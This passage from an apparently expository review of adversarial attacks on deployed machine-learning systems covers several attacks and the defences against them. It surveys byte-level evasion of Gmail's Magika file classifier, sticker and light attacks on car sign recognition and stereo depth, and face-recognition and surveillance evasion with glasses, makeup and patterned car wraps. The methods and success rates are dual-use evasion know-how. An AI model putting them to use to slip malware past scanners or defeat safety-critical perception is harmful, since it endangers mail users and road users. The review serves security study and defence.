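Few researchers calculate such costs. Of the 88 papers, 27% didn't mention economics, and only three gave an amount in dollars. Many count queries instead, which can be misleading, as a contest in 2021 showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but finished on day 42, while the third-placed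 contestant used 608 but worked alone and finished on day 12.

The winners put in less effort than the calendar time suggests, because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. They first planned to train substitute models, which takes many queries. But the ranking favoured teams that made few queries, and they dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred. Apruzzese and colleagues present the contest as evidence that attackers rely on knowledge of their field. The winners did rely on it, but the scoring encouraged them to, and a criminal who could send unlimited queries might have kept to the original plan.

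### How often outsiders have the necessary access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what outsiders could see and do. Only eleven (4.1%) reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model.

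Query limits tended towards the extremes. About 36% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, another 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Only 5% had a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed that many queries. They take this as a sign that research doesn't match practice. But this overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, which would be enough for the 800-query substitute attack on the Amazon and Google classifiers.

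These figures measure opportunities and don't show whether anyone used them. Respondents could report only the routes they knew about in their own systems, so the real exposure may be greater. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America. Some models may also be less private than their owners think. Nearly half of the respondents (48%) said they further train someone else's model on their own data. If the original is public, attacks built on it may transfer to the private version.

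### Attacking a model and attacking a system

In a product, a classifier is one component among many. A spammer on Facebook, for example, has to get through four layers of checks. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. Classifiers that examine the content of a post come last. Researchers usually attack this last kind, and they usually treat the classifier as the whole target. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only 20% included experiments on a real system.

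This arrangement makes the query attacks described earlier harder. They involve sending thousands of slightly different images, the sort of automated activity the first layer is meant to stop. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer caught it, and identical posts can get different responses for reasons outside his control. An adversarial example that fools the image classifier every time may still achieve nothing, because another layer can remove the post.

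The adversary can also make the system give a wrong answer even when the classifier works correctly. Some researchers have built pictures that show one object at full size and another after software shrinks them for the classifier. The classifier labels the shrunken picture correctly, so testing it alone would find no fault, but that label is wrong for the uploaded picture.

Evtimov and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one typical failure, a model that should have stopped an invalid input let it through, and later models had to process data they were never built for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

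Evtimov and colleagues also found that even attackers who knew every component and all the parameters rarely succeeded at the first attempt. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can therefore make an attack much harder without any change to the model. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and the researchers propose judging defences by how much they increase it. Making adversaries work through a camera also increases it, because printing and placing an object takes more effort than editing a file. In the researchers' video tests, the effect of such objects varied from frame to frame, and they suggest that a sudden inconsistency could serve as a warning.

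Whether extra components help depends on how they are connected. On Facebook, each layer can block a post on its own, so an adversary who fools one still faces the others. But if one component decides which of the others will examine an input, fooling it can let the adversary avoid the best of them.

### The file classifier in Gmail

Gmail had a component of the second kind. Scanning every attachment with every malware detector would be too slow, so Gmail first compares each file with known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google built and released publicly. It reads 1,536 bytes of a file and assigns it to one of 113 types. According to Google, Magika was 12% better than the earlier rule-based tools on a standard measure of accuracy and allowed specialised scanners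 to examine 11% more files. Its developers stated that they had not designed it to withstand attack.

For ordinary attachments, this was a clear improvement, because people who send each other invoices have no reason to disguise a file's type. People who send malware do have a reason, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what they could achieve, with Gmail's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and allowed only changes after which the file would still open and work as before. On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough to make it misidentify the file in 90% of cases.

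Malware that fools Magika must still get past Gmail's other checks. The researchers got a malicious PDF delivered to a second account of their own, but they had to make further changes to avoid those checks, and one of these changes could prevent some recipients' computers from opening the file. This single success shows that the whole system can fail, but not how often. The 90% figure applies only to Magika.

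The attack was so efficient because the public version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues could use their own computers to calculate gradients for the exact model they were attacking, without sending Gmail thousands of trial files. Anyone had the access needed for a white-box attack on this component, even though Gmail's owners could reasonably have called the mail filter as a whole a black box.

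Keeping the parameters private was not enough. Nasr and colleagues attacked a private model that differed from the public one only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Changing 10 bytes fooled it 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for the public model. But an adversary who trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them could regain most of the lost success rate. Altering which parts of the file the private model read also helped the defender, until the adversary trained enough substitutes with different settings.

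The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. More rounds would hide the input better but destroy the patterns the network needs to recognise a file type. With one round, accuracy on ordinary files remained high and the delay was under a microsecond per file. The simulated adversary knew how the defence worked but not the key, and trained 512 substitute networks with other keys. Its attacks, which changed 50 bytes, then succeeded only 20% of the time.

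The 90% figure is for an adversary who has the parameters, and the 20% figure is for one who has neither the parameters nor the key, so comparing them doesn't show how much sturdier the network became. Nasr and colleagues say that an adversary with full access could still defeat the new version. The defence mainly takes away knowledge that the public release had given, which is worth doing because most outsiders won't have the key. An adversary might still be able to attack the deployed system with a very large number of queries.

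The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Nasr and colleagues point out. In a photograph, a small perturbation helps to ensure that people still see the same object. Malware belongs to Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained class, where the file only has to work as intended. A file that still steals passwords after 1,000 changes is still malware, and the recipient is no more likely to notice 100 altered bytes than 10. An adversary who has to change 50 bytes instead of 13 may therefore face little extra difficulty. The count is still useful for comparing defences under the same conditions, and the fact that 13 bytes were enough shows how fragile the original model was.

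The case weakens one argument for the slogan about gradients, that an adversary always has something easier to try. Nasr and colleagues argue that calculating a few byte changes was easier here than the usual work of hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. They didn't measure the effort either method took, and they are researchers with expert knowledge of both the model and file formats, so the advantage might be smaller for a criminal. They report no sign that anyone had used the byte-change method against Gmail's customers.

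Their conclusion about defence is close to that of Evtimov and colleagues. Since nobody has found a complete solution to adversarial examples, they think engineers should make the learned component hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. By that standard, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time can be acceptable if there is an easier way to deliver malware. But the adversary can then use the easier way, so how much safer Gmail's users are depends on how hard that is.

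## Road signs and the cameras of cars

The researchers who attacked Gmail's file classifier could choose the exact bytes it would read. Someone who attacks a car's sign classifier can change only the sign or the light around it, and the classifier receives a camera image of the result. The printer, the distance, the weather, the lens and the camera's software all alter the attacker's perturbation, and any of them may erase it.

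### From the sign to the classifier

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described the constraints on an attack that alters a road sign. Printers can't produce every colour and get others slightly wrong. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light varies with the time of day and the weather. The adversary can alter the sign but not its background, whereas digital attacks normally alter both. The change also has to be large enough for a camera to register.

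Distance alone removes most fine patterns from a camera's image of a sign. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide spans 1,000 × 0.75 / 10 = 75 pixels at 10 metres, so each pixel covers one centimetre of the sign. At 40 metres the sign spans about 19 pixels, each covering 4 centimetres, and a checkerboard of one-centimetre squares blurs into grey. A coarser pattern remains visible to the camera from further away, but people can also see it.

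A car takes many pictures of each sign. At 30 frames a second, a sign in view for four seconds appears in 120 frames, and whether an attack succeeds depends on how the car's software combines them.

### Printed images and a moving car

Early experiments on adversarial examples gave the neural network image files directly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the classifier the cropped photographs. For each attack they used about 100 random images and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right once they have been printed and photographed.

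| Attack | Accuracy on image files | Accuracy on photos of prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Repeated steps, any wrong class | 28% | 49% | 40% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class | 1% | 60% | 72% |

The single-step attack worked almost as well on printed images as on image files. The classifier misread 64% of the photos of its prints, compared with 20% of the photos of unaltered prints. The attack that fooled the classifier most often on image files did so least often on prints, probably because repeated steps find subtler patterns, which blur and noise easily remove. Choosing images whose files the classifier had misread with high confidence improved the single-step attack's results on prints but worsened those of the repeated-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues took all the photos in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing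 almost straight at the page.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car never sees a sign from only one position. They mainly attacked YOLO, an object detector. It finds and classifies the objects in a whole scene, whereas a sign classifier needs a picture already cropped to the sign. They printed stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found only 45% as many signs altered by an iterative attack as unaltered signs, but at a metre and a half it found 96% as many.

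Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs. On one drive, it identified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames could protect a car.

The distance results are less reliable than they appear. YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at a metre and a half, so an attack had few correct detections to prevent. One attack on a separate sign classifier worked better at the longer distance, apparently because its pattern was coarser. Most importantly, every attack in the study was designed to fool the model on a single picture. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing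 conditions". If not, they expected adversarial examples to become a curiosity of little practical importance.

### Optimising over many views

An answer appeared the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the changes in viewpoint in the search itself, a method they call expectation over transformation. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and t a random change of view, such as a rotation, a shift, a change of size or a change of light. The attack looks for the x′ that maximises

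average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance between t(x′) and t(x) ].

The constant λ sets how much visible change the attacker accepts. At each step, the program draws a new set of random views, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the image in their average direction.

Suppose one design gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from 10 metres but 0.01 from 20 metres, while another gives it 0.6 from both. An attacker who uses only the 10-metre picture would choose the first design. An attacker who maximizes the average log probability over both distances would choose the second, because its average is −0.5 and the first design's is −2.3.

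In simulation, the classifier gave altered versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views. For three-dimensional objects, the program altered the colouring and treated rendering the object from each angle as part of the random transformation t. The average success rate over 200 simulated objects was 83.4%.

Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, after adding camera noise and printer colour errors to the simulated conditions. They took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It always classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly.

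These results answer the question Lu and colleagues had asked, but the perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. Small changes can work when the view hardly varies. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the office-printer experiment with six images and changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Ordinary attacks failed after printing, whereas attacks designed to account for the distortion often reduced accuracy to zero. The view from a car approaching a junction is less steady than in this experiment.

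### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same principle to real signs. They photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes of brightness and position. Their method chooses the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + printing penalty + average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target class).

The mask M equals one where a sticker may go and zero elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background. Tᵢ moves and tilts the stickers along with the sign in photograph xᵢ. The printing penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. To choose the sticker positions, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign under a norm that concentrates it in a few places, then restricted the mask to those places.

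One design was a poster that covered the whole sign with a faintly altered picture of it. The others used stickers on a real stop sign, shaped like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them. The researchers trained two small networks, one on 17 classes of American signs and the other on the German signs described earlier, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the stop sign as the chosen speed limit sign.

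| Design | Network | Standing camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white blocks | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti lettering | American signs | 67% | – |
| Black and white blocks | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary camera took 15 pictures of each design from between 1.5 and 12 metres, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving test, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. With so few correct readings, the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would make matters worse, because it would discard them.

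The attackers knew both networks completely, however, and cropped each frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture as expected. When they cropped the pictures of the block design more loosely, the rate at which the networks misread the sign as the attackers intended fell to 70% for the American network and 60% for the German one. Counting any misreading, the rates were still 90% and 100%, respectively.

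A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and the dispute continued over the detectors that do this. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's group used data that Eykholt's team had shared and, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), found that the sticker signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Two months later, three members of the group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reversed their position. Their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented physical objects that fooled the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt's team also extended its method to detectors. By the end of 2017, it was clear that a printed pattern could fool a detector as well as a classifier.

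Later researchers have looked for attacks that people are less likely to notice. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews experiments with reflected sunlight, shadows, flickering lights that leave stripes only in a camera's picture, and patches that show up only in headlights at night. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues used a moving row of near-infrared lights, visible to cameras but not to people, and reported high success rates against 12 sign-reading models at distances up to 20 metres.

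Printed patches still cause current research models to misread signs, but training can help. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed bars, covering about 19% of a real speed-limit sign, on four architectures at four distances. Standard versions read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with a new method did so in 12. The bars came from an attack on other models, so bars designed for the improved networks might cause more errors.

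### Tests on cars that people can buy

None of the road-sign experiments from 2017 attacked a carmaker's own system. Lu's team drove a Lincoln, but only to carry their own camera and computer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the built-in sign recognition of four recent car models, which they borrowed or rented. They took the four from a list of five that includes the Toyota Camry and the Tesla Model 3, but identified them only as C1 to C4.

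They chose three published attacks that make a detector miss a sign altogether: RP2, which is a later version of Eykholt's method, SIB and FTE. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they calculated each pattern on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both. These five pairs of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two public detectors, gave 30 combinations.

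The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, both of which involved stop signs on C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when their attacks transferred to other research models. Published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work on a given car. One of the two successful combinations used RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks (18.9%), and the other used SIB (46.1%). FTE had the highest published rate (89.8%) and had reportedly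 worked on an unidentified commercial car, but it never succeeded here.

The results are reassuring for most of the combinations, but C2 missed a stop sign on every run with each of two printed patterns. Wang and colleagues don't know why C2 was so vulnerable. They informed all four manufacturers and, under an agreement with the companies, concealed the models' identities. The tests show what an attacker could achieve, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried this on public roads.

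Three runs are also very few, since an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The real coverage is smaller, because their estimate includes every car sold by five brands and they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

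### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues then investigated why attacks that fool a detector so seldom fooled a car. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

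It makes sense for ordinary driving, since a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies. But it also changes what an attacker has to do. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake a sign, it only has to work once. If the car has m chances to store a sign, and the attack works at chance j with probability fⱼ, then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

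faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

Both formulas assume that the outcome in each frame is independent of the others. Suppose a car examines ten frames on its way to a sign. One attacker has a pattern that hides a real stop sign in 80% of frames, and another has a fake sign that the detector accepts in 20%. The table gives each attacker's chance of success under two rules for when the car displays a sign.

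| The car displays a sign if it detects one in | Hiding attack, 80% of frames | Fake sign, 20% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of the ten frames | 99% | 0.6% |
| Any one frame | 11% | 89% |

Consecutive pictures of a sign look much alike, so real frames are not independent. If each attack always succeeded or failed on all ten frames together, the hiding attack would work on 80% of approaches and the fake sign on 20%, whichever rule the car used. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent frames. A designer who adds memory so that the car misses fewer real signs still makes the car easier to fool with false ones.

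To see how much this matters for published attacks, Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding patterns and tested them outdoors against research models at distances of up to 30 metres. They compared the average success rate per frame with the rate their formula gives for a car with memory travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | Known model, per frame | Known model, with memory | Other models, per frame | Other models, with memory |
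|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against the known model, RP2 worked in every frame taken between 25 and 30 metres from the sign, but in only 10% of frames taken between 5 and 10 metres. An average over all distances does not show this difference, which matters because a car with memory would detect the sign at close range and remember it.

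SIB also has a version that fakes signs. Against a known model, it succeeded about a third as often as the hiding version when each frame was counted separately. With memory included, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. This advantage was calculated with the formula and not tested on the four commercial cars, where the tests covered only hiding.

Memory explains part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%, since the higher figure averages over frames and the lower one counts whole approaches to a sign. It can't explain all of the gap, because C1 showed no memory and never missed an altered sign, while C2 had memory and missed two. The models inside the cars must differ from the public ones in other ways that affect these rates.

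The low speed in the car tests probably favoured the cars too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, and less than 4 seconds at 30. If the car can store a sign once a second and a hiding attack works 80% of the time, the formula gives the attacker a chance of success of under 1% at the lower speed and about 41% at the higher one. The two successes on C2 are more worrying because they occurred under these conditions.

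### Pulsed light and the camera's own processing

An attacker can also interfere with the image before it reaches a detector. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) to show dark and bright areas in one image. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, keeping bright details from the short exposures and dark ones from the long exposures. This works as long as the light stays the same. If a lamp flashes every 10 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond exposure catches about five flashes, while an exposure of less than a millisecond usually catches none, so the camera has to merge exposures that imply different brightness levels for the same scene.

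Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tried this on eight real camera platforms, without access to their internal software. At 2 metres in low light, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze home security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured strength. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, as it does in poor visibility, but never did so under steady or irregularly flashing light.

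Images from other cameras became brighter instead, or lost contrast in one area. Even with a camera that doesn't merge exposures, more than a quarter of the frames were at least 50% darker, though very few reached 80%, so merging doesn't explain all of the disturbance. In simulations, the light had little effect by day, and at night its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a device that adds the driver-assistance software OpenPilot to ordinary cars. The car stayed parked with the light 3 metres in front of it. A traffic cone appeared at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, whereas a pedestrian appeared brighter and surrounded by glare. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. The researchers can't tell which part of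 the software caused this, and they don't claim that the car would have failed to brake. A car with radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would still have readings from those sensors.

They also tried a defence that discards any exposure whose brightness doesn't fit with the others. In a simulated camera, it removed the spoiled exposure in all 756 test cases and cut the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%. In this test, the light spoiled only the longest of three exposures, but in a real camera it might affect several at once.

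### Stripes and the measurement of distance

Some cars and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the left and right pictures than a far one. If it shifts by s pixels, the focal length is f pixels and the cameras are B metres apart, then

distance = f × B / s.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. To find the shift, the software looks for the part of the right picture that best matches a given part of the left. If a surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels (distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres) match about equally well, and the software may select the wrong one.

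According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), this weakness affects both conventional matching software and neural networks. Sara Rampazzi's team tested several sensors and models in simulation, and also used a real vehicle at a controlled site. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system placed part of it closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The university's account gives no success rates and doesn't identify a commercial car, so it's hard to judge how often the attack would work in traffic.

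In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated pattern on a small patch barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres instead of the true 7, so the researchers optimised the gaps between the repeated elements. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched general kinds of pattern and found that repeated blocks were among the three most useful features. It tested the resulting patches with industrial cameras on a small unmanned vehicle. A stereo system's two cameras see a surface from slightly different angles, and *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) found that a texture had little effect unless its design took both views into account. It also found that attacks transferred less well to one newer type of depth model. Its system test used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform.

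Rampazzi's team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. These changes are worth making even if nobody attacks a car this way, because an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error.

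## Face recognition, surveillance cameras and models that read images and text

The people in front of a face recognition system or street camera may themselves want it to fail. A thief wants a stolen phone to accept him as its owner. A fugitive wants to go unrecognised, and someone on the way to a lawful protest may want the same. By contrast, a driver wants the cameras in his car to read the road correctly, so attacks on them normally come from other people.

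Developers have traditionally tested face recognition by comparing photographs of different people, none of whom has tried to look like anyone else, and counting how often the system confuses them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, called this the assumption of "zero-effort attackers", which amounts to assuming a benign environment.

### Printed glasses and makeup

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames with a printed pattern that made neural networks misidentify the wearer. They used the term "dodging" for untargeted attacks and "impersonation" for targeted ones, in which the wearer passes for a particular person. The researchers knew the networks' architecture and parameters. One network, which chose among 10 people, correctly identified 97.4% of ordinary test photographs, and another, which chose among 143, correctly identified 96.8%.

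Three of the researchers wore the frames, and dodging succeeded at least 80% of the time for each. Impersonation was less predictable. A white man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of attempts and a South Asian woman passed for a Middle Eastern man equally often, but a Middle Eastern man passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. With only three wearers and short lists of candidates, the study is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a police database with millions of faces. But it showed that an attacker could fool a good face recognition network without editing the image file, a year before the experiments with stickers on stop signs.

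Sharif and colleagues also wanted the attack to be deniable. A customer in odd glasses can plausibly blame chance if a shop's camera fails to recognise her, which she couldn't do in a mask. A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), describes frames that worked more reliably and attracted less attention.

Other researchers used light and makeup to fool face recognition systems. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), one team projected patterns onto the faces of 50 people and fooled two open-source systems and one commercial one. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), participants walked past two cameras connected to a face recognition system whose parameters the attackers didn't know. The system recognised them in 47.57% of frames without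 makeup, in 33.73% with randomly chosen makeup and in 1.22% with makeup designed to mislead it.

Whether 1.22% is low enough depends on how the system combines frames. If one match in 100 frames triggers an alert, and the frames are independent, the chance of an alert is

1 − (1 − 0.0122)^100 = 71%.

If the system requires ten matches before raising an alarm, participants wearing makeup would almost never trigger it, while people without makeup almost always would. An operator who requires several matches to avoid false alarms therefore makes the system easier to evade.

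### Photographs and masks

Attackers can usually fool a face recognition system more easily without a calculated pattern. A presentation attack means showing the sensor anything intended to mislead it. The term covers printed glasses, but testers mostly use it for photographs, videos on a screen and masks. Sharif and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had impersonated people with 3D-printed masks and pictures from social networks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) calls a 3D mask of someone else's face the most obvious choice for avoiding identification, and the same mask can also be used to impersonate that person.

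In May 2023, the British consumer organisation Which? reported that a photograph printed on ordinary paper had unlocked 19 of the 48 recent phone models it tested. Unlocking them this way required no knowledge of their software.

The usual defence is a second classifier that decides whether the camera is looking at a live face. An impostor with a photograph has to get past both classifiers, so

chance of success = P(detector misses the photo) × P(photo matches the owner).

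Suppose a phone wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. A good photograph of the owner might match 98% of the time, and the detector meant to reject photographs might miss 5% of them. An impostor with such a photograph would then have a 4.9% chance of unlocking the phone, 490 times the error rate measured on strangers. The recognition network is correct when it matches the photograph, because the face in it is the owner's.

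The international standard for such tests defines two error rates: the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine and the share of genuine faces that it rejects. Testers must report the first rate separately for each type of attack. An average can hide the type most likely to succeed. If a detector stops 99% of paper photographs, 97% of videos and 40% of silicone masks, it stops 79% on average, but an impostor who knows the separate rates can choose a mask and get past it 60% of the time.

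In September 2023, NIST published a test of 82 detectors from 45 developers against nine types of attack, such as holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. Some detectors handled two or three types well, but none handled all nine. The test covered only software that works on ordinary images, so it doesn't apply to phones that also measure the depth of a face. Google's rules for Android phones, which take the hardware into account, require a face or fingerprint reader in the strongest security class to accept no more than 7% of attacks, even of the type that works best. The limit for accepting a stranger's own face or fingerprint is much stricter, which suggests that these attacks are hard to stop.

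### Patches that hide a person

A camera system that counts or follows people must first detect them. Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium attacked this step in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They optimised a single patch over many photographs of people to lower the score that YOLO, the object detector from the road-sign experiments, gave for the presence of any object. It had to work across differences in build, clothing and posture, whereas stop signs all look alike. With the patch added to test photographs, YOLO found about 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% when the patch contained random noise. The World Economic Forum (2019) described a printed version that hangs round the wearer's neck.

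Artists have since turned the idea into clothing. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera running YOLO while the green box labelled "PERSON" vanished each time he held up a shirt by Simon Weckert. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station, but he can't say whether it works on them because the police haven't disclosed which software they use. He expects to need a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, and Koebler notes that many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work.

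Another idea is a shirt covered in imitation number plates, meant to fill a plate reader's records with false entries. *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, which opposes the cameras, warns that such clothing is "not a proven countermeasure", since many systems also check the shape, speed and position of a vehicle.

### The wrapped car at Def Con

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that log passing vehicles for American police forces and private customers. It has at least 135,000 in the United States, according to *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026). The software records number plates and, the company says, a vehicle's make, colour, damage and stickers. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security specialist Bill Swearingen had someone drive a 2009 Toyota Yaris, covered in a computer-generated pattern, past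 one of these cameras. He said afterwards that the test had proved the pattern effective.

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how Swearingen developed the pattern. A program generated a pattern, tested it on detection software, and adjusted it if the software still recognised the object underneath. Swearingen ran about 31 million tests in a year, or roughly one per second. He reports success against all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software associated with Flock's cameras, police body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI.

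Swearingen may have needed different patterns to beat different detectors among the 11. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he says that he has beaten every model he tested but is still searching for one pattern that works across many models at once. That would fit other research, which finds that attacks on detectors often transfer poorly, especially to transformer-based ones. The 31 million tests were also digital. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) infers from them that the patterns can fool Flock's cameras, police body cameras and devices running Clearview's software, but a company may have retrained an open-source detector or added other checks. The only evidence about a real Flock camera comes from the Yaris.

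A video of the tests, released a few weeks later, makes the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocks the driver's view. Swearingen had already said that the wheels were a problem.

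### The detector and the recording

The pattern on the car's wrap affects the vehicle-detection software, not the camera itself. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, writes that the camera recorded the Yaris but the detection software logged nothing, so a person watching the footage would still see a car. The wrap left the number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal.

Carscoops gives a different account of what the camera keeps. According to Swearingen, the camera takes and saves a photograph only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. The accounts are compatible if the camera films continuously and stores only the pictures that pass this threshold, but neither report makes this clear. If the footage is kept, an officer who knows roughly when the car went by can find it and read the plate, but if only flagged pictures are kept, a car that fools the detector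 leaves no image to check.

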